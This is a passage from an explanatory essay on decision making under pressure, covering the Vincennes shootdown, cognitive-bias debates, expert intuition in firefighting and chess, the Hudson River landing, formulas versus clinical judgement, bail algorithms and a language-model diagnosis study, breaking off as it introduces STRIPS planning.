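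Fogarty wrote that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and he also considered simpler explanations. The crew member might have read out the range, which was falling, and his listeners might have taken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two figures himself. Some of the testimony was also unreliable, since the 7,800 feet that one supervisor remembered was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea. Part of the gap between the tapes and the testimony could therefore have arisen in memory, after the decision.

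The mistake spread because other people did not check it. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent because he trusted the people who made it. In laboratory studies of groups under stress, both leaders and members become more receptive to information from others, which can help when the information is right. The Pentagon repeated the mistake after the emergency, when its first public statement said the plane was diving and at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

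Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered. Fogarty believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

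The captain of the nearby USS Sides saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat, partly because of its path past his ship. But the two captains differed in more than their expectations, since the Sides was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading towards it. The case is good evidence that a trained crew can believe the opposite of what its displays show, but weaker evidence that expectation was the cause.

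### Are the biases really errors?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that many well-known biases depend on how researchers pose the question. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so he doubted that a judgement about a single event could break the rules of probability. He also pointed out that people often make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of probabilities. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about 65 per cent of people judged that a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all, which is impossible. When people were asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, about 25 per cent made this mistake.

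Gigerenzer similarly argued that people appear overconfident because quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers, which mislead people whose knowledge is usually reliable. When he and his colleagues asked people which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger, overconfidence almost disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people can seem overconfident or underconfident, depending on the method, also fits his argument.

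The dispute extends to base rates, the overall frequencies of different cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants read that the group had 70 engineers, and others that it had 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds in the group multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. The odds for the same sketch should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times higher in the group with 70 engineers. Participants gave almost the same answers in both conditions. Gigerenzer and two colleagues found that people made more use of the proportions when they drew the sketches from an urn themselves and could see that the choice was random.

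Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that Gigerenzer was attacking a position they did not hold. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* had described heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective". They had themselves reported that using counts reduced bias, but it did not remove every bias. The experiment with famous names, for instance, found a bias even though it asked about frequency. Gigerenzer answered that terms such as "availability" were so vague that a researcher could use them to explain almost any result afterwards.

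The bet on seven red marbles avoids most of Gigerenzer's objections because the draws are repeatable and nobody disputes the probabilities. People still preferred the worse bet, but its chance of winning was only two percentage points lower. The wheel of fortune produced a much larger error, but people at work rarely make estimates after hearing an irrelevant number. The first number they hear usually carries some information, so a dispatcher who starts from a caller's estimate and adjusts it a little may be acting sensibly.

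An experiment can reveal a real bias without showing how much harm it does in practice. Researchers who study decisions in the field treat that harm as a separate question, and *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) includes a chapter by Jay Christensen-Szalanski on how practitioners should apply the laboratory findings.

### Training against bias

Warning people about a bias may do little to reduce it. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found that telling people about anchoring in advance did not reduce it. Longer training has done better in some trials. In a 2019 study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, 290 business students played a training game about confirmation bias either before or after working on a business case in one of their courses, without knowing that the two were connected. Those who trained first were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior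 option that their first hypothesis favoured. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, but the students' choices did not affect anyone's safety.

Results in medicine are less encouraging. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students on an emergency rotation to recognise and counter common biases. In a controlled trial with 191 students, published in 2014, the training did not reduce diagnostic errors.

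Sílvia Mamede and colleagues had more success in 2010 with a change of method. In their study, second-year hospital residents made more mistakes on cases that looked like a disease they had recently seen, as availability bias would predict. Their accuracy improved when they went back over the cases and listed the findings for and against each diagnosis. This took extra time, which an emergency may not allow. Li makes the same point about checklists for pilots' decisions, and Gaines about the formal planning process that military staffs use to counter bias.

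Changes to equipment or routine can take less time in the moment than careful reflection. The large screens in front of the Vincennes' captain could not show altitude as it changed, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding this feature. Crowe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm any important report that arrives just before the captain fires. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser could have done that by looking at his own console.

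## When can an expert's fast judgement be trusted?

Fire officers decide where to send crews and hoses while a building burns, often within seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options.

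### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An officer first recognises the type of situation from cues such as the colour of the smoke and the construction of the building. This brings to mind what to expect next and the usual actions, with the most typical first. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out that action and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the officer adjusts it or considers the next one.

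One rescue commander found an unconscious driver in a crashed car whose doors would not open. Crews usually prised the metal apart with a hydraulic tool, but he noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He pictured his crew pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how they would support the man's back. He went through it in his mind at least twice, found no problem and gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

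Expectations can also help an officer detect that he has misread the situation. In another incident, a crew sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of a house fire, with little effect. The house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. The officer did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues suggest he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water.

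The model explains how people find a good enough option quickly, which Simon's account of satisficing does not. In the earlier example, a dispatcher who checked assignments in random order needed about 100 tries, or eight minutes, to find an adequate one. If experience instead brings to mind options that are each adequate four times in five, the dispatcher will need 1.25 tries on average, or about six seconds.

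The first adequate option an expert thinks of may not be the best. One officer had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from a metal support on a motorway bridge. In less than a minute he considered and rejected a harness, a rescue strap and a new way of using the strap, then chose a firefighter's ladder belt. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

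### What the interviews show

Klein and colleagues examined 156 decision points in 32 incidents. They counted a week-long fire at an oil pumping station as three incidents and reported its figures separately because the local firefighters had no experience with anything like it.

| How officers chose | Other incidents | Pumping-station fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 117 | 10 |
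| Compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 134 | 22 |

Officers relied on recognition at only 45 per cent of the decision points at the pumping station, compared with 87 per cent in the other incidents. This fits the idea that recognition depends on experience. But the pumping-station officers also had more time and usually decided in groups, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. Across all the incidents, officers made about 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute.

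The percentages depend partly on what the researchers counted as a decision. The researchers included any point where another option existed, and often had to suggest one because the officer could not think of any. If they had counted only the choices officers found difficult, the share made by comparing options would probably have been higher.

Memory is another problem, since 13 of the incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. An officer who briefly weighed two options might remember only the one he chose. The interviewers first asked about deliberate comparison, to avoid leading the officers towards the recognition account. But the researchers relied on their own inferences for much of the coding, and did not formally test whether different coders would agree.

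The interviews are therefore good evidence that experienced officers often act without being aware of comparing options. They cannot show that the officers chose well, because Klein and colleagues did not assess whether the decisions were correct.

### Is the first option a good one?

In 1995 Klein, Steve Wolf, Laura Militello and Caroline Zsambok tested this by asking 16 chess players at two levels of skill to think aloud while choosing moves in four positions. They then compared the first move each player mentioned with strong players' ratings of the possible moves. The first moves were much better than moves picked at random from the legal ones. This supports the claim that skilled people can reach a reasonable option without generating many.

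In a 2003 study, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed 85 young handball players video scenes of an attack, froze the picture and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players gave their first answer immediately, then listed other options and chose the one they thought best. Coaches rated the earlier options more highly than the later ones. Players who listed more options tended to make worse final choices, because they had more opportunities to abandon a good first answer.

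Both experiments relied on other experts' ratings to judge the players' choices, so they would not detect an error that players and raters shared. The handball players also responded to a screen, with no opponent running at them. Still, the experiments measured the quality of first options, which was not possible from the fire officers' recollections.

### Chess against the clock

Chess provides a better measure of how speed affects decisions because computers can now judge moves more accurately than any person. In an earlier study from 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall used human raters to compare masters with weaker club players in normal games and in fast games that allowed only a few seconds a move. The quality of play fell more for the weaker players in the fast games, as we would expect if masters rely more on recognition and less on working out sequences of moves.

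Gobet and Simon (1996) reached a similar conclusion in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* by studying a top grandmaster's games against about half a dozen strong opponents at once. His playing strength was only slightly lower than in tournaments, although he had much less time for each move.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, disputed the word "slightly". They noted that the player, Garry Kasparov, lost about 100 rating points, enough to move him from first in the world to around tenth. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 100 points below an opponent can expect to score 36 per cent of the available game points.

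Their own evidence came from online games and world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits shortened. If strong players relied mainly on fast recognition, a shorter limit should have increased their advantage. The researchers concluded that slow calculation matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Even fast games may leave some room for calculation, as *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues, so success in them doesn't prove that a player is using recognition alone.

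### Error rates by skill, time and difficulty

Chess moves can be checked exactly in positions with six or fewer pieces, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play in all of them. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used 24.6 million decisions from these positions by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players. It defined a blunder as a move that turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

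Their measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they called β. A player choosing at random would blunder at a rate of β. Real players did much better, and a simple formula roughly matched their blunder rate:

r = β/(c − (c − 1)β).

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate rates:

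| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

Skill reduces errors at every level of difficulty, but the formula gives a top player in a very dangerous position a higher error rate than an amateur in a moderately dangerous one. In the raw data, players rated around 2,700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90 per cent of possible moves were blunders than players rated 1,200 did when 30 per cent were.

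Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which decisions would be blunders, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves so that guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from difficulty alone were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for skill and 53 per cent for the time left on the clock.

Time may matter more than these data suggest, because each player had only three minutes for the whole game. The blunder rate rose sharply when players had less than about ten seconds left and barely changed above that, but even players with two minutes left had to move quickly, so the data cannot show what half an hour of thought would have achieved. Extra seconds reduced errors proportionately more for stronger players, which supports Van Harreveld and colleagues.

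In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not explain this. The positions may have resembled others in which a different move was correct, so that experience misled the stronger players.

Longer games give a better idea of what deliberation adds. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analysed 80,359 moves by professional chess players who had at least two hours each. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the move the computer rated best. The difference was 1.6 points after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the position and the time left.

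Slow moves include more of the hard choices, because players stop early when the answer is clear and continue when it isn't. The lower quality of slow moves therefore does not show that thinking makes moves worse. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, choices based on weak evidence are likewise slower and less accurate, but stopping sooner would make them even less accurate.

Comparing professional chess players with a computer of similar strength gives clearer evidence that time pressure harms decisions. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, limited a chess program to searching 12 moves deep, which made it about as strong as the professionals, and gave it the same 106,391 positions they had faced. The researchers used a much stronger version of the program to judge both sets of moves. An extra hour on the clock was associated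 with a 3.9-percentage-point higher chance that the person would do better than the limited program, and a 2.5-point lower chance of doing worse.

In more complex positions, people departed from the limited program's standard more often, with both better and worse moves becoming more common. Zegners and colleagues attribute the better moves to intuition and experience, though they did not observe how the players thought. They estimate that each extra minute of thought raised the chance of a departure by 2.2 percentage points, although they write in their abstract that faster moves departed more often.

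### Two conditions for reliable intuition

Chess players can develop good intuition because the rules never change and mistakes often show within a few moves. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein, who had spent his career studying expert skill, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his studying human error, agreed on two general conditions for developing such intuition. The environment must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

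Confidence does not show whether a judgement meets these conditions, because a person can learn a false pattern and feel as sure of it as of a real one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advised examining the environment and the person's history of learning instead.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well for common types of fire. Heat, smoke and building materials follow the same physics each time, and an officer usually sees within a minute whether water is working. But a commander with 20 years' experience of house fires may have had very little practice with chemical tanks. The physics was just as regular at the pumping station, but the local crews had not had the chance to learn it.

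In emergency medicine, feedback varies more from one task to another. A doctor who opens a blocked airway sees the result almost immediately, but one who sends home a patient with chest pain may never hear that the patient had a heart attack the next day, and will remember the case as a success. The same doctor can therefore have reliable intuition about airways and poor intuition about whom to send home.

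Experts can use cues that nobody has written down. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported that experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them. Some of the cues the nurses described did not appear in the nursing literature. Such accounts suggest that a skill exists, but measuring its accuracy would also require counting false alarms and missed infections.

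Rare military events usually fail the second condition and sometimes the first. An officer who meets a type of attack three times in a career cannot learn much from it, because even a worthless cue that is right half the time has a one in eight chance of being right all three times. Enemies also hide or fake cues. Few naval officers in 1988 can have had real practice at telling an attacking fighter from an airliner in the middle of a battle, so the captain of the Vincennes had little basis for a reliable intuition.

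Kahneman and Klein thought war, like poker, was uncertain but not hopelessly unpredictable. A good poker player can lose a hand, but the best choices still improve the odds. Exercises can supply the missing practice if they reproduce the real cues. A crew that has trained only with attacking aircraft, for example, will have no practice at recognising a harmless one.

### How ignoring information can help

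Even with regular cues, a person may have seen too few cases to learn how much each one matters. A heuristic that leaves most of them out can then predict better than a method that uses everything. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained why in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), using a standard result from statistics. When a method estimates a quantity from a sample of past cases,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

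Bias is how far the average estimate, over many possible samples, would be from the truth. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. A method that ignores information often has more bias, but it can have much less variance because fewer quantities have to be estimated from the sample.

Suppose a dispatcher wants to estimate the average driving time to a district. Individual trip times have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The dispatcher can average past trips to that district or use the citywide average, which is 2 minutes too low for the district but is based on thousands of trips.

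| Past trips to the district | Error of district average (6²/n) | Error of city average (2²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 |

The city average gives the dispatcher a better estimate than the district's own record when that record covers only four trips, but a much worse one when it covers 36. The result also depends on how much the district differs from the city average. If the city average were 6 minutes too low for the district, its squared error would be 36, and even two trips to the district would give a better estimate.

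Gigerenzer and Brighton described research by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim. Managers at a clothing retailer treated customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for nine months. This rule classified 83 per cent of customers correctly, compared with 75 per cent for a statistical model that also used the number and timing of earlier purchases. At an online music retailer, a similar rule and the model were equally accurate.

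The argument gives some support to simple rules in rare emergencies, which offer few past cases to learn from. But it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that the rule keeps the most important information. For example, a rule that sends the nearest crew by map distance works well until a bridge on the route closes.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived.

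The cockpit recording in the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2010) shows him considering places to land one after another, much as the fire officers considered options. About 20 seconds after the collision, he told the controller he was turning back towards LaGuardia. Within a minute he had rejected a runway there and said they might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but gave that up too. A little over two minutes after the collision, he said they would be in the river.

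Investigators later used a flight simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who knew what was going to happen turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed.

| Runway | Successful landings | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 5 | 7 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Teterboro 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 15 |

One simulator pilot instead waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and choose a response, and the landing failed. The investigators concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

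A single delayed run is weak evidence about the exact odds of reaching a runway. But even the pilots who turned immediately failed in nearly half their attempts, and a real aircraft that fell short could have crashed into a crowded city. The delayed run also shows why comparing every option thoroughly could have been dangerous. The aircraft lost height while the crew considered where to go, so a runway that was within reach at first might have been out of reach by the time they finished.

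Sullenberger had never landed an airliner on water, and the airline had not trained its pilots for it in a simulator. He could still have reliable intuition for much of the judgement the emergency required, because he had almost 20,000 hours of flying experience. Judging whether an aircraft can reach a particular place depends on height, speed and rate of descent, which pilots deal with on every flight.

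The airline's checklist for losing both engines fitted the situation less well. It assumed that the failure had happened at high altitude, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. This kept the electrical supply and the automatic flight protections working.

Despite his experience, he let the aircraft fly more slowly than he intended during the final approach, which made it harder to soften the landing and contributed to damage to the fuselage. The investigators thought stress and workload had probably narrowed his attention.

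## Why do simple formulas often beat experts who have the same information?

Even an expert with long practice and quick feedback may judge the same case differently on different days. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same case, which removes inconsistency, one of the two components of error, though the answer can still be wrong.

Suppose a drive takes 10 minutes, and a dispatcher estimates it on five occasions as 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes. The estimates average 10, so the dispatcher has no bias. A rule that always answers 12 is biased, because it is 2 minutes too high every time. Their average squared error splits up as it did for the driving-time averages, with the square of the noise in place of the variance:

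mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared because each error is the bias b plus a deviation n, and its square is b² + 2bn + n². The middle term averages zero because the values of n average zero.

| | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |

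The biased rule has half the dispatcher's error. Averaging independent estimates from two equally good dispatchers would reduce the error to 4, the same as the rule's, and averaging four would reduce it to 2. But squared error is not always the right measure of harm, because it is the same for an ambulance that arrives two minutes late as for one that arrives two minutes early.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

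In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information mentally. In statistical prediction, a clerk could get the answer from a formula or table based on past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. The statistical method did at least as well in all but one, which he scored for the clinicians and later regarded as a tie. The clinicians always had the information that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more.

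William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl put the experts' share of the same studies even lower, at "not more than 5 percent". In Grove's review, experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, though interviews might seem to suit human judgement.

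The usual result was therefore a tie or a modest win for the formula. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar advantage for statistical methods in mental health predictions, 13 per cent in the most rigorous studies. Few of these experiments involved a deadline. But when time is short, a formula that only matches the experts still has an advantage, because it gives an answer as soon as someone has entered the data.

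### Replacing experts with models of themselves

Besides being consistent, a formula has usually been fitted to the outcomes of past cases. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, separated these two advantages by fitting formulas to experts' judgements instead of to outcomes.

Goldberg used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then checked both the psychologists' ratings and the 29 formulas against the patients' diagnoses.

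The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86 per cent of comparisons. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg built the formulas using a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons.

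An imitation can beat the original because it leaves out the expert's inconsistency. It also leaves out any real insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so the result depends on which loss is larger. The algebra behind Goldberg's comparison can be written as

r = ms + d.

Here r is the psychologist's accuracy, m is the formula's accuracy, and s is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the psychologist's ratings. The last term, d, is the accuracy the psychologist gains from departures from the formula that turn out to be right. For the typical psychologist, m was 0.31, s was 0.77 and d was about 0.046, which gives an r of 0.28. Departing from the formula lowered accuracy by m(1 − s), or 0.071, and the correct departures added back only about 0.046. The psychologists saw some things that the formulas missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than those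 insights raised it.

Goldberg also described an earlier experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The correct rule depended on combinations of these features, so a weighted sum could not reproduce it exactly. After training, one person's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers. A weighted sum that imitated those judgements still did better, with a correlation of 0.89.

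Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than imitating them with a formula. The average of all 29 ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula that imitated this average. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, leaving little for the formula to remove. But averaging requires 29 people to rate every patient, which is rarely possible in an emergency.

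An imitation also keeps its expert's biases. A formula fitted to the choices of the dispatcher who underestimates driving times across the river will repeat the mistake on every shift. Goldberg's best imitation reached 0.43 and the typical one was well below that, while the best weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

### Equal weights

A formula can do well even if nobody has worked out the best weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined formulas that put each piece of information on the same scale and add them up. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with teachers' ratings of the same students several years later. An equal-weight sum of test score, previous grades and quality of college had a correlation of 0.48. A formula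 with weights fitted to past students reached only 0.38 on new ones, because weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

Equal weights lose little because two sums of the same ingredients tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two unrelated scores, on the same scale, really deserve weights of 2 and 1. The correlation between the correct sum and the equal-weight sum is

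(2 + 1)/(√5 × √2) = 0.95.

The correlation is even higher if the scores tend to rise together. It drops to 0.77 when the true weights are 10 and 1, so equal weights work poorly when one attribute matters far more than the others. Using equal weights also requires knowing which attributes are relevant and whether each one helps or hurts, so Dawes gave experts an important role in choosing what to measure.

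One very simple formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that in one data set, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite. The formula fit these couples strikingly well, but 42 couples are too few to show how accurate it would be elsewhere.

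The admissions result probably makes the committee look worse than it was. Teachers could rate only the students the committee had accepted, so if the committee had correctly rejected the weakest applicants, the correlation would not show it. Comparisons of judges and algorithms in the courts have the same problem.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In the United States, a judge often has to decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant until trial. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of these decisions in New York City that used a machine-learning algorithm trained on defendants' records. In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New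 York law told judges to consider.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is not enough to check these figures, because researchers cannot see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see. Suppose two young men have identical records, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom and the judge jails him. An algorithm trained only on the released man would treat both as safe.

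Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. Defendants came before judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar groups. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, then count those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants, all with known outcomes, to compare with the strict judge's 80. The algorithm did better in such comparisons too.

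The method tests the algorithm only when it jails more people than lenient judges do. To estimate what would happen if it released people whom every judge had jailed, the researchers had to make assumptions about outcomes nobody had observed. The claim that the algorithm could jail fewer people is therefore less certain than the claim that it could choose better whom to jail.

Judges may also have goals that the algorithm doesn't account for, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. In the simulation, violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's test in a new setting and found that an algorithm trained to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges. If the judges had departed from their usual practice mostly because of useful things they noticed in court, an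 algorithm that imitated them should have done worse.

### Doctors and a language model in an emergency department

All these methods need someone to turn each case into numbers or categories first. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can work from a nurse's or doctor's written notes. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports a comparison that included real cases from a Boston emergency department.

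*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The researchers picked patients at random and used their records from three moments: triage, when urgency is first assessed, the first examination by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. For each moment, two experienced doctors and OpenAI's o1 model listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written them. When asked to guess which, they answered "can't tell" more than 80 per cent of the time.

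The published version covers 76 patients. At triage, the model listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1 per cent of them, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the two doctors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. With more detailed information, the model reached 82 per cent and the doctors 70 to 79 per cent, as reported in Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. The model's lead over the better doctor was nine patients at triage and about two later on. With only two doctors and 76 patients at one hospital, chance could explain much of that gap.

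Listing the correct diagnosis is also easier than acting on it. In the 2024 version, a preview of o1 included the right answer for 78 per cent of a set of difficult published cases but put it first in only 52 per cent. A doctor in an emergency may have to start treating one possibility before ruling out the rest. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about who needs care first, where to send patients and what to do immediately, and that diagnostic accuracy matters less for these decisions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, similarly wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

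The same study reported a much larger gap on treatment plans, where the model scored 89 per cent and doctors 34 per cent. This evidence is weaker because it rests on five written cases and the doctors' scores came from an earlier experiment. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter by allenlimd, argues that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to a better model, but calls the emergency-department experiment "well-engineered".

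Giving the doctors and the model the same information made the comparison fair, but it meant the doctors could not examine patients or ask them questions, as they usually would. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), the researchers point out that doctors normally use images, sounds and nonverbal cues as well as text. The study therefore shows that the model used written records well, but not how it would compare with a doctor at the bedside.

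### When the expert knows something else

The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and defer to a simple formula. One objection is that an expert may know something important that the formula leaves out. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

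Meehl worried that experts would find broken legs too often. Suppose the formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the man will go out, or odds of 9 to 1. His friend notices that he looks tired, which is twice as common on nights when he stays at home as on nights when he goes out. The odds drop to 9 to 2, but the chance that he will go out is still 82 per cent. To justify predicting the opposite, the friend needs a fact at least nine times as common on nights when the man stays at home, such as a broken leg, and most hunches are weaker evidence than that.

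Extra information seems to help doctors. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic formulas were "rarely superior to clinical judgment". Usually, one method missed fewer cases of disease and the other raised fewer false alarms. This differs from the pattern in Grove's review, but doctors treating real patients can often draw on more information than the few items in a formula. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that extra information, along with chance, explained the few studies in which experts did better.

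Studies of overrides test more directly whether experts use such information well. In a 2018 study, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. The managers might have cared about something other than how long people stayed, but the researchers found no sign that these workers were more productive.

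Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since a judge who overrules it only because she prefers to release fewer people has not made a worse prediction. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to recent dramatic events.

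## How does an automated planner search its options, and what limits it?

The formulas in the bail and hiring studies scored people one at a time. An automated planner's task is often harder because it has to build its options by combining actions, and an action that looks useful now may interfere with a later one.

### Describing a problem to a planner

Someone first has to describe the problem in a form that a program can search. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action changes one state into another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced a notation of this kind in 1971 with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver.

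Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, illustrates the notation with three blocks. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Three actions reach the goal:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
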